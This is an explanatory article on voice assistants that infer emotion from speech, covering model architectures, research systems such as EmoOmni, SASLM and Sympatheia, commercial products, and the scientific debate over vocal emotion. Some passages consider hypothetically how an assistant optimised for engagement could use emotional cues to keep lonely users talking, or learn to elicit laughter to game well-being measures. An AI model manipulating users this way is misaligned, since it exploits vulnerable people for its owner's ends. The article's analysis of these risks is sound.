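# Voice assistants that sense emotion: manipulation, oversight, consent and regulation

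## How voice assistants hear emotion and answer with it

A voice assistant is a computer program that people talk to and that replies aloud. Older assistants turn speech into text, use a language model to write an answer, and read it out in a synthetic voice, so they respond only to the words. Newer assistants process the sound itself, so they can also respond to how a person speaks. They reply within a fraction of a second, in a voice that can laugh, soften or speed up.

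Affect sensing means estimating a person's emotional state from signals such as the voice. An assistant that does this well might notice that a caller is confused, or comfort someone who is upset. The same ability could let a company time its persuasion for when a person is vulnerable. It also makes some older questions about chatbots harder: whether safety monitoring can keep up with live speech, whether speakers have agreed to let a machine estimate their feelings, and which laws apply. People who study these assistants disagree about whether the assistants mostly help, whether anyone can read emotion from a voice at all, and whether manipulation is the main danger. Much of that disagreement depends on how much of a speaker's voice reaches the model and what the model does with it.

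### What a voice carries besides words

Paralinguistic cues are everything in speech apart from the words: pitch, loudness, pace, pauses, voice quality (breathy, creaky, tense), sighs and laughter. They serve several functions at once, including expressing emotion. *Emotional and Interactional Prosody across Animal Communication Systems*, a comparison of human and animal signals, describes how low pitch and a lengthened final word signal that a speaker is about to finish. A low, drawn-out "fine" might therefore express resignation or just mark the end of a turn.

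Researchers describe emotions either with categories, such as anger or joy, or with scales. The two most common scales are valence, which is how pleasant the state is, and arousal, which is how activated the person is. Fury is low in valence and high in arousal, gloom is low in both, and contentment is high in valence and low in arousal. Someone who says "I'm fine" in a flat voice probably sounds low in arousal, but their valence is harder to judge because they could be miserable, tired or distracted.

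### From waveform to label

Speech emotion recognition is the task of predicting an emotion label or score from recorded speech. A classic system starts from the waveform, a list of air-pressure readings that a microphone typically takes 16,000 times a second. Software cuts this list into overlapping frames of about 25 milliseconds, starting a new one about every 10 milliseconds, because the sound of a voice stays roughly steady for that long. For each frame it computes features: the fundamental frequency (heard as pitch), the energy (heard as loudness), some numbers for the shape of the spectrum, and small irregularities in the vibration of the vocal folds (heard as roughness).

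Two seconds of speech give around 200 frames, which is too much detail for a simple classifier, so the software summarises them using measures such as average pitch, pitch range, loudness slope and the share of time spent in silence. A classifier then turns these numbers into a probability for each emotion category, or a regression model turns them into scores for valence and arousal. For the flat "I'm fine", the classifier's output might be 55% neutral, 35% sad and 10% everything else.

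Newer recognisers replace the hand-designed features with a neural network that learns its own features from large amounts of audio. Both kinds learn from labelled recordings, where the label is either the emotion listeners thought they heard or the one an actor set out to portray. The system therefore predicts that label and does not measure what the speaker felt.

### One sentence through three architectures

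Suppose a person says "I'm fine" to an assistant, quietly and slowly, with little change in pitch. What happens next depends on the assistant's architecture. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), OpenAI's launch announcement for its current voice models, distinguishes three architectures.

In a cascaded system, a transcription model first turns speech into text. "I'm fine" can produce the same transcript whether the speaker sounds cheerful or upset, in which case the language model receives the same input and nothing later in the chain can tell the two apart. The assistant may well answer "Great! What can I help you with?" in its standard voice. The original ChatGPT Voice worked this way. In *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), OpenAI acknowledged that the main model "can't directly observe tone, multiple speakers, or background noises", and that it could not output laughter or express emotion.

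A cascade can preserve some of the speaker's tone. A developer can run an emotion recogniser beside the transcriber, pass on something like "I'm fine [sad, 0.6]", and instruct the synthetic voice to speak gently. *Bridging What the Model Thinks and How It Speaks* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes cascaded systems in which a speech-understanding model infers a style prompt for the voice. But the system then keeps only the label and loses anything in the tone that the recogniser's categories leave out.

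A turn-based speech model is a single model that takes in and produces audio but waits for the user to finish speaking before it replies. ChatGPT's Advanced Voice Mode was one. An encoder converts the recording into a series of numerical vectors, which the model processes instead of text. A flat "I'm fine" and a cheerful one give the model different inputs, so its replies can differ.

Whether a user's tone affects the reply depends on the encoder and the training. Wang and colleagues describe the usual listening pathway as oriented towards meaning, and they added a second encoder for the user's raw audio to preserve paralinguistic cues. A buyer can therefore infer little more from "speech in, speech out" than that tone could affect the reply. Turn-based models also have trouble with pauses. They detect the end of a turn by silence, so the assistant may start talking when a speaker hesitates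 after "I'm".

A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *The Batch*, compares it to a telephone call and the turn-based design to a walkie-talkie. OpenAI says GPT-Live decides "many times per second" whether to speak, keep listening, pause, interrupt or call on a tool. When the user hesitates before the flat "I'm fine", such a model processes the hesitation as it happens. It can stay quiet, say "mhmm", or begin a reply and change it when the user sighs halfway through.

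The full-duplex design may also lose a speaker's tone on harder questions, much as a cascade does. GPT-Live hands these questions to a separate model and keeps talking while that model works. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026), which announces the developer version, describes that model as a text model, such as GPT-6 Astra. A text model receives a speaker's tone only if something upstream puts the tone into words. The voice model still controls how the answer sounds.

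### Emotion with a name and without one

Tone can influence a reply in two ways. In explicit affect sensing, the system at some point produces a word or number that stands for the person's state, such as "sad, 0.6", or a line of written reasoning that the user seems upset. In implicit affect sensing, the vectors that encode the audio differ between a flat and a cheerful voice, and this difference carries through the network and leads to a gentler reply without the system ever producing such a label.

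If a system labels emotion explicitly, an engineer can log the label, show it to the user, delete it, or check it against what the user reports. Implicit sensing produces no such label, so a company could truthfully state that it stores no emotion data while its product treats sad and happy callers differently.

Outsiders can still look for implicit sensing in at least two ways. They can keep the words the same, vary the voice, and compare the replies. If they have access to the model's internals, they can also train a very simple classifier, called a linear probe, to predict emotion from the internal vectors. A successful probe shows that the vectors contain information about emotion, but not that the model uses it, so comparing replies is the more direct test.

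### How the reply gets its expression

Producing an expressive voice is a separate problem from detecting emotion in the user's. Wang and colleagues observe that speech models often understand a conversation well but speak with flat intonation, because the internal states that drive their speech developed for predicting text. Two research systems from 2026 address this problem, one with an explicit approach and the other with an implicit one.

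Tian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmoOmni*, take the explicit route. Their 7-billion-parameter model receives video as well as audio and writes out its reasoning before it answers. It first describes the emotional cues it picks up, then the user's likely intention, then a strategy for responding, and finally the reply itself. They write the process as a chain of probabilities:

$$P(Z \mid M) = P(z_p \mid M)\,P(z_a \mid z_p)\,P(z_s \mid z_a)\,P(z_t \mid z_s)$$

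Here $M$ is the audio and video, $z_p$ the perceived emotion, $z_a$ the inferred intention, $z_s$ the strategy, $z_t$ the text of the reply, and $Z$ all four together. A small language model then converts the strategy into a speaking instruction (one example calls for a voice "full of playfulness"), and a speech synthesiser follows it when reading the text aloud. Each step depends on the one before, so an early mistake affects the later steps. If the model interprets the flat "I'm fine" as contentment, it will plan a cheerful strategy, and the synthesiser will speak the reply in a cheerful voice.

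On a Chinese test set, an AI judge scored how well the emotion in the spoken replies suited the user, from 0 to 2. EmoOmni averaged 1.67, against 1.20 for the model that Tian and colleagues started from. When they gave EmoOmni a transcript of the user's words in addition to the sound and picture, its score for analysing the user's emotion fell from 1.97 to 1.75, and its score for the spoken replies fell to 1.59. Tian and colleagues suspect that the model shifts to analysing the text when it has a transcript. If so, a model can receive the user's tone intact and still give more weight to the words.

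These scores deserve some caution. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the answers and also wrote the reasoning examples that EmoOmni learned from, so it may favour answers in its own style. Tian and colleagues did run separate subjective tests to check its judgements. Much of the training material came from films and television, where people show emotion more plainly than in everyday life. Because the system also uses the picture, its results don't show how much the voice alone contributes. Tian and colleagues leave real-time, full-duplex use to future work.

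Wang and colleagues built SASLM, a "self-aware" speech language model with 3 billion parameters, which takes the implicit route. The name refers to the reuse of the model's own internal states and has nothing to do with consciousness. As the model composes a reply, each word comes with a hidden state, the vector from which the model predicts text. A small added network compresses that hidden state into a shorter description of how to say the word. The description then adjusts the word's representation before the speech generator turns it into sound. Training maximises

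$$\mathbb{E}\big[\log p(Y^S \mid F_Y, R_G)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(Z_Y \mid H_Y)\,\|\,p(Z_Y)\big)$$

The first term rewards the model for making the recorded speech $Y^S$ likely, given the adjusted words $F_Y$ and the user's own audio $R_G$. The second penalizes the information that the descriptions $Z_Y$ retain from the hidden states $H_Y$, with $\beta$ setting the strength of the penalty. The speech generator already receives the words, so including information about the next word in the descriptions would add to the penalty with little benefit. This leaves emphasis and intonation as the useful information for the descriptions to carry. The default distribution $p(Z_Y)$ also ties each description to the previous one, so the tone changes gradually over a sentence instead of jumping from word to word.

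SASLM was given no emotion labels to steer its voice, although in a last stage of training it graded its own spoken replies on emotion, prosody and naturalness. Even so, a linear probe recovered emotion categories from the compressed descriptions with 64.5% accuracy, compared with 41.4% from the hidden states and 18.1%, close to chance, from the plain word representations. These vectors belong to the model's own reply, so the probe does not reveal the user's feelings. It does show that a system can organise its behaviour by emotion without stating one.

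In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues removed the user's audio from the input to the speech generator, and the rating for emotional fit dropped from 4.21 to 4.10 on a five-point scale. When they substituted the meaning-oriented representation of the user's speech, the rating was 4.08. The differences are small, and the judge was again an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the results are consistent with the user's manner of speaking, and not just the words, shaping the voice of the reply. Both teams warn that expressive speech could be used for emotional manipulation, and Tian and colleagues prohibit commercial use of their model.

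### How fast people and machines reply

People leave little silence between turns in conversation. In *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (2009), Stivers and colleagues found that speakers of all ten languages they studied, some from small indigenous communities and some spoken by many millions, avoid both overlaps and silences. According to the summary in *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*, the average gap between a yes/no question and its answer was 208 milliseconds, with Japanese speakers at about 7 milliseconds and Danish speakers at about 469. The popular figure of 200 milliseconds is therefore an average over a wide spread, and it may be too high. *Human turn-taking development*, a review of how children learn to take turns, cites a newer study of 24 languages that found an average of 59 milliseconds.

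*Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* explains why keeping up in conversation is hard. People need at least about 200 milliseconds to react to a signal they expect, but 600 milliseconds or more to find a word and prepare to say it. They can only keep up by planning their answer while the other person is still talking. A full-duplex model can likewise process incoming speech while it prepares or produces its own, whereas a turn-based model has to wait for the speaker to finish.

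The cascaded version of ChatGPT Voice took an average of 2.8 seconds to respond with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. In May 2024, OpenAI reported that GPT-4o could respond in as little as 0.232 seconds and averaged 0.32 seconds, within the human range. Published response times have not improved much since. McNeal (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Live, cutting voice response times*, reports that Google gives 0.39 seconds to the first audio for Gemini 4 Live, its newest voice model. That is more than three times faster than Google's previous model but no faster than OpenAI's 2024 average, though the two companies may not have measured the same thing. OpenAI published no latency figure for GPT-Live at its launch.

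Developers now put more of their effort into replying at the right moment. Nuance Labs' *Meet Emma, the First Nuplex Persona* (2026) treats reply speed as a product decision and instead compares systems' timing with people's. On 1,785 questions from the company's recordings of real conversations, its own model's reply times overlapped with those of the original speakers 89% of the time, compared with 35% for the next closest system. The company ran this test itself on its own data, and the timings for GPT-Live and Gemini Live included network delay, so the size of the lead means little. Comparing reply times with people's is still sensible, because an instant answer to a hesitant "I'm fine" may be the wrong one.

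### What companies offer in late 2026, and what they claim

OpenAI launched GPT-Live on 8 July 2026 as the new engine of ChatGPT's voice feature, with a smaller version for free users. It said then that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like Voice and Dictation. Dictation only turns speech into text, so the number who hold spoken conversations must be lower, but it can't be worked out from the combined figure.

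OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the launch, describes models that can follow "pauses, interruptions, and changes in pace". These are paralinguistic cues, but the document presents them as cues to timing, and OpenAI does not claim there or in the launch announcement that GPT-Live infers emotion from the voice. It does promise expressive responses, and it lets developers set an agent's tone, pace and style through written instructions. The company also runs safety checks during conversations. GPT-Live could still sense emotion implicitly, since a model that works on raw audio can learn to vary its replies with the speaker's tone even if its developer doesn't advertise this.

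Google claims that its models respond to emotion. Its *Advanced audio dialog and generation with Gemini 2.5* lists a feature called affective dialog, in which the model responds to the user's tone of voice, and notes that the same words spoken differently can lead to very different conversations. Google Cloud's *Gemini 2.5 Flash with Gemini Live API* tells developers that models can "understand and respond appropriately to users' emotional expressions", and Google Cloud's *Configure Gemini capabilities* describes the feature as a setting they can configure.

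Consumers got something similar in November 2025, when Google widely released updated speech for its Gemini Live assistant, as Android Authority's *Gemini Live's native audio model helps it speak more like a human* (2025) reported. Google had promised that the update would take account of intonation, rhythm and pitch. The company said a user who sounds stressed might get "a calmer, more measured voice" in response, as quoted in 9to5Google's *Gemini Live native audio more widely rolling out on Android*. It is unclear from these descriptions whether the system first produces a label such as "stressed" or adapts without one.

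Google began to release a successor, Gemini 4 Live, on 2 December 2026. It reached the Gemini app, the voice mode of Google Search and Samsung's smart glasses. Li and Crew (2026), in *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*, promote its faster audio and its choice of more than 2,000 voices. McNeal's report on the launch covers speed, accents and video but does not mention affective dialog, so Google's claims for Gemini 2.5 may or may not apply to the new model.

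Hume AI, a New York company, built its business on the explicit approach. At launch in 2024, its Empathic Voice Interface returned scores for dozens of vocal expressions along with the transcript, and developers could store those scores or pass them to a language model.

Nuance Labs released Emma, a full-duplex character with a face and a voice, on 9 November 2026. Both come from a real actress who worked with the company to capture how she listens, reacts and speaks. The company uses "natural emotions" to mean the joy, sadness and anger that Emma displays as a consistent character with her own squints and long blinks. This claim about what Emma expresses doesn't establish that the system estimates what the user feels. The first people to talk to Emma told the company that the experience was amazing and a little unsettling.

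## The case for assistants that respond to emotion

Supporters of emotion sensing argue that an assistant that ignores tone serves its users badly and sometimes puts them at risk. Rosalind Picard, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, made this argument decades before the current products in *Affective Computing* (1997), which shares its name with the research field she founded.

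### Picard's programme

Picard built her case partly on how people behave with computers. Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford had found that people rated a computer's performance more kindly when that same computer asked for the rating than when a different one did. Even computer science students, who knew that machines have no feelings, treated them socially. Picard concluded that people bring the habits of human conversation to a machine, including watching for a sign that the listener has understood. Without one, they repeat themselves, which she suggested may be why frustrated users keep clicking on something that doesn't work.

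Picard's main example was a computer piano tutor that can distinguish distress, interest and pleasure. It gives harder exercises to an interested pupil and slows down for a frustrated one who keeps making mistakes. If the pupil seems distressed but plays correctly, the cause could be a sticky key or a requiem that the pupil finds moving, so the tutor may need to ask. She added that the tutor should not always try to make the pupil happy. It uses the pupil's emotion to judge how the lesson is going, but the goal is still for the pupil to learn the piano.

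In *Affective computing*, Picard (2003) defended imperfect emotion recognition as still useful, much as an unreliable weather forecast is. Her group recorded one person's bodily signals over several weeks and could tell eight emotions apart with 81% accuracy, against 12.5% for guessing. She warned readers not to conclude that computers recognise emotions 80% of the time, because the software only had to choose among eight options. She also argued that a machine that can talk can ask "how's it going?" when its reading is uncertain.

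Picard still believes in the technology but objects to how many companies use it. "I'm really troubled," she told TIME, because companies are not using it to help people flourish (Pillay, 2026, *‘We May Have a Crisis on Our Hands’*). She singled out companion chatbots, whose makers earn more the longer people use them, when speaking to Christopher Watkin, who hosts a podcast for the Gospel Coalition. She also stressed that emotion recognition cannot reveal what a person feels.

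### The cost of missing distress

The safety argument applies Picard's point to people in trouble. Two-thirds of regular AI users turn to AI at least once a month for emotional support or advice on sensitive personal issues, according to data from 70 countries that Pillay cites. Some of them will not put the trouble into words, and an assistant that works only from a transcript cannot detect it in their voice. Someone who asks for the nearest hospital in a steady voice may be visiting a friend, but someone who asks while gasping may need an ambulance. Someone who says "yes, I've got that" slowly and uncertainly may not have understood how many tablets to take.

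On this view, a developer who removes the voice from the input is choosing to let the assistant miss whatever the user's words conceal, rather than adopting a neutral default. Few people would excuse a helpline worker who ignored a caller's tone.

The argument is convincing about what a transcript loses, but it doesn't establish that a model that detects distress will respond well to it, and it leaves out false alarms. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 callers are in hidden distress, and a detector catches 8 of them but wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It will flag 107 callers, 99 of whom are not in hidden distress. That many false alarms may be acceptable if the assistant only asks how the caller is doing, as Picard suggested, but not if it sends an ambulance.

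### Accessibility and health

Picard told Watkin that about one person in ten has alexithymia, difficulty noticing or naming one's own emotions, and that the rate among autistic people is closer to half. Someone with alexithymia may not notice a meltdown coming until it is too late to calm down. Picard thinks bodily measurements can help people understand their own reactions, although she considers the stress readings on most consumer devices inaccurate.

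Picard's clearest health example is a watch that detects seizures. If the wearer does not cancel the alert, the watch calls for help and shares their location. The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared the watch's algorithm, and Picard says that people are five or six times more likely to survive a life-threatening seizure if someone is with them. This is good evidence for narrow, medically tested monitoring, but weaker evidence for sensing emotion, because doctors can confirm a seizure more firmly than they can confirm sadness.

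UbiMyTherapist, a prototype from the University of Ottawa, is closer to an emotion-sensing assistant. It runs on ordinary smartwatches, phones and earbuds (University of Ottawa, *uOttawa researchers build mental health assistant powered by AI*). Its inputs are heart rate variability, tone of speech and written text (Popa, 2026, *Researchers built an AI therapist that reads your smartwatch and earbuds*). The system combines its estimate of the user's emotion with their history and with material from cognitive behavioural therapy, a common talking treatment. It can respond when the user reaches out or start the conversation itself. Supporters mainly value its ability to start conversations, because a very anxious person may be unable to ask for help.

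In a pilot with 24 participants, the thesis *Emotion-Aware Digital Twin for a Large Language Model-Based Personalized Therapy Solution* compared its full prototype with plain GPT-4o, GPT-4o with a tailored prompt, and GPT-4o with retrieved therapy material. The full prototype adds both emotion estimates and the user's history, so this comparison can't isolate the benefit of sensing emotion.

In *Exploring Expert Perspectives on Wearable-Triggered LLM Conversational Support for Daily Stress Management* (2026), experts tried EmBot, a chatbot that starts a conversation when a wearable detects stress. Several liked the idea of turning a sensor reading into an empathic conversation. But they wanted the system to consider location, activity and sleep too, presumably because climbing stairs can also make the heart race.

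### Sympatheia, a worked design

*Sympatheia* (Dindar, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes an emotion-sensitive voice assistant from input to reply. The team, at Columbia University, built it on GLM-4-Voice, an open turn-based speech model with 9 billion parameters. The assistant can detect emotion from the user's speech alone, but it can also accept an explicit signal, a pair of numbers between −1 and 1 for valence and arousal. These numbers can come from a camera, a body sensor, a written description of how the user feels, or a control the user sets.

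Most emotion classifiers produce probabilities for named emotions, so the system has to convert these into a pair. Dindar and colleagues gave each of 12 emotions a fixed position, or anchor, on the two scales. The system averages the anchors, weighted by probability:

$$\hat z = \sum_k p(y_k \mid x)\,\mu(y_k)$$

Here $x$ is the sensor's input, $p(y_k \mid x)$ is the probability of emotion $y_k$, and $\mu(y_k)$ is its anchor. The anchor for sad is (−0.75, −0.65) and the anchor for tired is (−0.15, −0.75). If a classifier gives 60% sad and 40% tired, the result is (−0.51, −0.69), a sensible point between the two. The average works less well for emotions that lie far apart. An even split between excited and angry yields about (−0.05, 0.88), which is close to the anchor for surprised, so the assistant would respond to surprise even though the classifier gave it no probability.

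The system writes the pair into the model's instructions as plain text, and the model generates a spoken reply. To teach it what the numbers mean, the team created about 18,000 synthetic exchanges. Some 12,000 pair an emotional question with a suitable answer. The other 6,000 come from 500 neutral questions, each with 12 different answers, one per emotion, so that only the numbers tell the model which answer fits. Training minimises

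$$-\sum_t \log p_\theta(y_t \mid y_{<t}, \mathbf{x}, z)$$

which rewards the model for predicting each piece $y_t$ of the example answer from the pieces before it, the user's speech $\mathbf{x}$ and the pair $z$. The team left out the pair in a third of the non-neutral examples, so that the model would also learn to work from speech alone. The answers do not simply mirror the user. An angry user gets a calm, firm voice, and a sad one gets a warm, gentle voice.

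When the questions were neutral and each system received the user's emotion explicitly, an AI judge gave Sympatheia 4.37 out of 5 for empathy, against 3.64 for the next best system and 1.76 for the original GLM-4-Voice. Twenty human raters also preferred it, with a mean of 3.86 against 3.32 for the runner-up. The raters read the emotion on a screen and judged whether the reply suited it, so their scores don't measure how it felt to receive the reply. The scoring instructions also required low marks for any reply that ignored the stated emotion, so the test measured how well an assistant responded to emotion on the assumption that it should.

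The lead almost disappeared, at 4.74 against 4.69, when the systems had to infer emotion from expressive speech. Even that test provides little evidence about hidden distress, because the team had asked for questions whose wording also showed the emotion. A smaller study came closer to testing this by having ten people act out emotions on camera while asking neutral questions. Without the camera's estimate, the replies scored only 1.98. The participants' voices may have carried little emotion, but the result provides no evidence that the model could detect emotion from tone when the words didn't express it.

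Dindar and colleagues also compared different sources for the explicit signal, using neutral questions throughout.

| Source of the signal | Empathy score with it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Face, from stored photographs | 3.64 | 1.92 |
| Written description of feelings | 3.57 | 1.63 |
| Face, from live webcam | 3.39 | 1.98 |
| Brain activity | 3.14 | 1.75 |
| Eye tracking | 3.05 | 1.75 |
| Heart activity | 2.76 | 1.84 |
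| Skin conductance | 2.74 | 1.84 |

The scores come from different batches of test data, so small gaps between rows mean little. Still, a written description helped about as much as a camera and more than any body sensor. If users can and will describe their feelings, asking them may achieve most of what sensing would, with less intrusion. Sensing has a clearer advantage when they can't or won't.

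Accuracy also matters. When the team added random errors with a standard deviation of just 0.1 to both numbers, the score fell from 4.32 to 3.79.

Dindar and colleagues rule out covert emotion surveillance, manipulation and impersonation. They also exclude diagnosis, decisions about eligibility and other high-stakes uses unless someone validates and governs those uses separately. They want users to opt in, to know which signals the system collects, and to be able to turn off the emotional adaptation. They warn that estimates may vary with culture and disability, so a system may misread some of the people the accessibility argument is about. The team released its model weights under Apache 2.0, which does not restrict how people use a model. The exclusions are therefore advice, although the underlying GLM-4-Voice model has its own licence.

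### Rules from developers who favour the technology

The most detailed guidelines come from the Hume Initiative, a nonprofit linked to Hume AI. Its *Guiding Principles* are beneficence, emotional primacy, scientific legitimacy, inclusivity, transparency and consent. Beneficence means deploying a system only if its benefits to well-being substantially outweigh its harms. Emotional primacy means that a system should serve people's emotional well-being and not treat emotion as a means to another end, such as sales or engagement. The Initiative also lists uses it will never support, including psychological warfare and "optimising for user engagement", according to AOL's *Are you 80% angry and 2% sad*, which notes that Hume AI's chief executive was among the Initiative's members.

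The Hume Initiative's *Ethical Guidelines for Empathic AI* cover technology "explicitly designed to respond to cues of emotion", so they arguably leave out a general voice model that senses emotion without being designed to.

Hume AI's *Use case guidelines* require commercial customers to follow the Initiative's rules and tell them not to treat the company's expression labels as direct inferences about feelings. The company's practice is harder to judge. Its *Acceptable Use Policy* (2025) bans impersonation, encouragement of self-harm and other abuses, but it mentions neither the Initiative nor engagement. Aegis Ventures, an investor in Hume AI, lists "2x Higher Engagement" for mental health coaching calls among the results of its products. Doubled engagement could mean that more people finish a useful programme, or that they find it hard to stop.

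Voluntary rules also bind only the companies that adopt them. eWeek's *Google Pulls Top Talent From AI Voice Firm Hume AI* (2026) reported that Alan Cowen, Hume AI's chief executive, left for Google DeepMind with several engineers in January 2026 as part of a licensing deal. They had worked under the Initiative's rules and now build products for a company that sets its own rules.

### Who chooses the objective

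All of these benefits depend on what the assistant is trying to achieve. Let $s$ be the emotional signal, $a$ the assistant's reply and $R$ whatever its owner wants more of. If the assistant can choose its reply after seeing the signal, and uses the signal correctly, then

$$\mathbb{E}_s\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a, s]\Big] \;\ge\; \max_a \mathbb{E}[R \mid a]$$

Extra information never lowers the best result the owner can expect, whether that result, $R$, is the user's health, the company's sales or the minutes spent talking. An assistant can use the same signal to comfort a lonely person or to keep that person talking. McStay and Bakir call this risk "fiduciary misalignment", meaning a mismatch over whose interests the AI serves. McStay chaired the group that developed a recommended practice on emulated empathy for the engineering body IEEE.

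Supporters largely accept this. The Hume Initiative warns that an AI which uses emotional behaviour to pursue a third party's goals can learn to exploit people. It proposes making well-being the objective instead. In an interview with the podcast network TWiT, Cowen also favours systems optimised for people's long-term well-being.

This reply depends on a measure of well-being that an assistant can't easily game. The Hume Initiative's *Measuring Well-being* recommends using several measures, including people's own reports in the days or weeks after use. It ranks user satisfaction low, noting that satisfied customers also buy tobacco. But its most direct objective measures include laughter and a positive tone of voice, which an assistant could learn to elicit during a conversation without improving anyone's life. The Initiative advises checking these measures against self-reports, which would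 catch some of this gaming.

Experiments are also needed to test this reply. The Initiative wants developers to test how a system affects well-being before release by randomly assigning users to different versions. A useful trial would independently vary whether the assistant can respond to tone and whether its developer has optimised it for engagement or for well-being. Supporters should expect the ability to respond to tone to improve people's lives when the assistant is optimised for well-being. If it makes their lives worse when the assistant is optimised for engagement, the critics are right about the danger too.

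Existing evidence falls well short of showing that assistants that respond to emotion help users rather than manipulate them. In her 2003 article, Picard described a month-long exercise programme in which her student Tim Bickmore compared two computer characters, one of which asked about users' feelings and expressed concern. Users liked and trusted that character more and were more willing to continue with it, on both day 7 and day 27. But a manipulative assistant would also be designed to produce liking, trust and a wish to continue, so those ratings can't distinguish it from a helpful one.

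Even a favourable trial result would apply only to products optimised for the objective tested, and customers can't see what a company optimises for. The Initiative calls in its measurement standards for public access to anonymised well-being results from some of the largest deployments. Publishing these results regularly would let outsiders check whether users are better off.

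## The case that emotion cannot be read from a voice

Picard accepts that emotion recognition cannot reveal what a person feels. Critics think this concession is more significant than it looks. If tone is a poor guide to emotion, an assistant that softens its voice when a user sounds sad will often be consoling someone who is only tired, and a company that scores its callers for anger will be measuring something other than anger.

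The dispute is hard to follow because people use "accuracy" for three claims: that listeners agree a recording sounds sad, that the speaker felt sad, and that a machine can reproduce the listeners' label. Experiments on the voice have mostly tested what listeners hear, not what the speaker felt. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, criticise researchers for writing "accuracy" when they have only measured agreement.

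### Two theories of emotion

The basic-emotion view comes from the American psychologist Paul Ekman. *From seeing to showing* recounts how Ekman argued from cross-cultural research that people everywhere recognise certain facial expressions. He proposed that six emotions (happiness, sadness, anger, fear, disgust and surprise) exist in all cultures and combine into more complex ones.

For the voice, the theory relies on physiology. Fear or anger changes a person's breathing and muscle tension, which alters the sound of speech. In *Communication of Emotions in Vocal Expression and Music Performance*, Juslin and Laukka (2003) predicted from this that listeners would recognise basic emotions in a voice, even across cultures and from an early age, and that each emotion would have its own pattern of acoustic cues.

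The main rival is the constructionist view of Lisa Feldman Barrett, a psychologist at Northeastern University. On this view, "anger" names a varied collection of episodes with no physical pattern in common. Each time, the brain interprets the body's state using past experience, learned concepts and the situation, so anger at a manager and anger at a jammed printer may look and sound different. Northeastern University's *Context reconsidered*, a summary of one of Barrett's later articles, describes the psychological meaning of any individual signal as "entirely relational". If that is right, an emotion should sound different from one situation to another, and a given sound should accompany more than one emotion. Listeners from different cultures should also agree more about valence (how pleasant or unpleasant the speaker's feeling is) than about categories such as anger or fear.

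The two camps disagree less than they seem to. Dacher Keltner and Daniel Cordaro, who work in Ekman's tradition, deny that any set of facial or vocal cues corresponds one-to-one with an emotion. They and their colleagues expect variation around a typical pattern, which culture and self-control modify. The camps still dispute how large the variation is, and whether enough of the pattern survives for anyone to infer the feeling from the sound.

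Critics cannot claim that the whole field agrees with them. Barrett and colleagues cite a 2016 survey by Ekman in which 80% of 149 emotion researchers saw compelling evidence for universal facial or vocal signals of some emotions. The survey did not cover how much those signals vary, so a respondent could have agreed with Ekman about universality and with Barrett about the products.

### What the evidence on faces shows

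Barrett and colleagues reviewed more than 1,000 published findings, according to the Association for Psychological Science, and almost all of their argument concerns faces. They start from a point about probability. An app that labels a smiling person "happy" needs to know how likely happiness is, given a smile. Many experiments measure the reverse, which is how often happy people smile. For an emotion $e$ and a cue $c$, Bayes' rule connects the two:

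$$P(e \mid c) = \frac{P(c \mid e)\,P(e)}{P(c \mid e)\,P(e) + P(c \mid \text{not } e)\,P(\text{not } e)}$$

Reliability means the cue usually appears when the emotion does, so $P(c \mid e)$ is high. Specificity means the cue rarely appears without the emotion, so $P(c \mid \text{not } e)$ is low. Generalisability means both hold outside the laboratory and in other cultures. Barrett and colleagues add validity, which requires independent evidence that the person was in that emotional state. They say studies almost never address it.

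Faces did poorly as a guide to emotion. In a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants, which Barrett and colleagues cite, the expected facial configuration appeared in an average of 19% of emotional events. Its intensity had an average correlation of 0.32 with a measure of the emotion. Both figures are better than chance but weak. Specificity is mostly unknown, because few studies reported how often people make the same face without the emotion. On generalisability, Barrett and colleagues found no study that systematically measured spontaneous facial movements during emotional events in small, remote societies. They concluded that people sometimes scowl in anger, but that a scowl is not enough to diagnose it.

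The point about probability applies in full to speech, because it holds for any cue, whether a scowl or a raised voice. The 19% figure describes facial muscles, so it does not carry over. A voice may well be more informative than a face in some respects, because people can keep their faces still but can't talk without producing some pitch, loudness and pace. But speakers also use pitch and pace to mark emphasis or the end of a turn, so any given sound has many possible explanations other than emotion.

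### What listeners agree on

Listeners do agree about voices. Juslin and Laukka reviewed 104 studies of vocal expression and combined the results of 60 listening experiments. Because the experiments offered different numbers of answers to choose from, they converted the results to a common scale,

$$\pi = \frac{P(k-1)}{1 + P(k-2)}$$

where $P$ is the proportion of correct answers and $k$ is the number of options. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect score gives 1. The average was 0.90 when speakers and listeners shared a culture and 0.84 when they did not. These numbers look higher than they are. In a test with six options, which is about the average number of emotions in the studies, they correspond to roughly 64% and 51% correct, against 17% for guessing. That is still far better than chance.

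Recognition drops more across cultures for some emotions than for others. The score for anger fell only from 0.93 to 0.91, while the score for happiness fell from 0.87 to 0.74. *Second Language Ability and Emotional Prosody Perception* describes an earlier meta-analysis with the same pattern and suggests that outsiders may have less need to recognise positive emotions if those emotions serve to bond a group.

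Later work also finds agreement across languages. *Processing emotional prosody in a foreign language* found that German and Hebrew speakers could identify anger, fear, happiness and sadness in each other's language without knowing that language. Alan Cowen, later the head of Hume AI, worked on a larger study of this kind, in which people in India and the United States judged short speech samples from speakers in five countries. *The expression of awe* reports that both groups reliably identified 12 emotions.

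Juslin and Laukka found that speech typically became faster, louder and richer in high frequencies in both anger and happiness, and slower, quieter and duller in both sadness and tenderness. The main cues therefore seem to indicate arousal better than they distinguish one emotion from another. Consistent with this, listeners often confused sadness with tenderness but seldom with happiness. Listeners may still tell anger from happiness by combining several weak cues. *Music Communicates Affects, Not Basic Emotions* explains this "lens model", in which each cue is an uncertain sign of an emotion but the cues overlap enough for listeners to recognize it.

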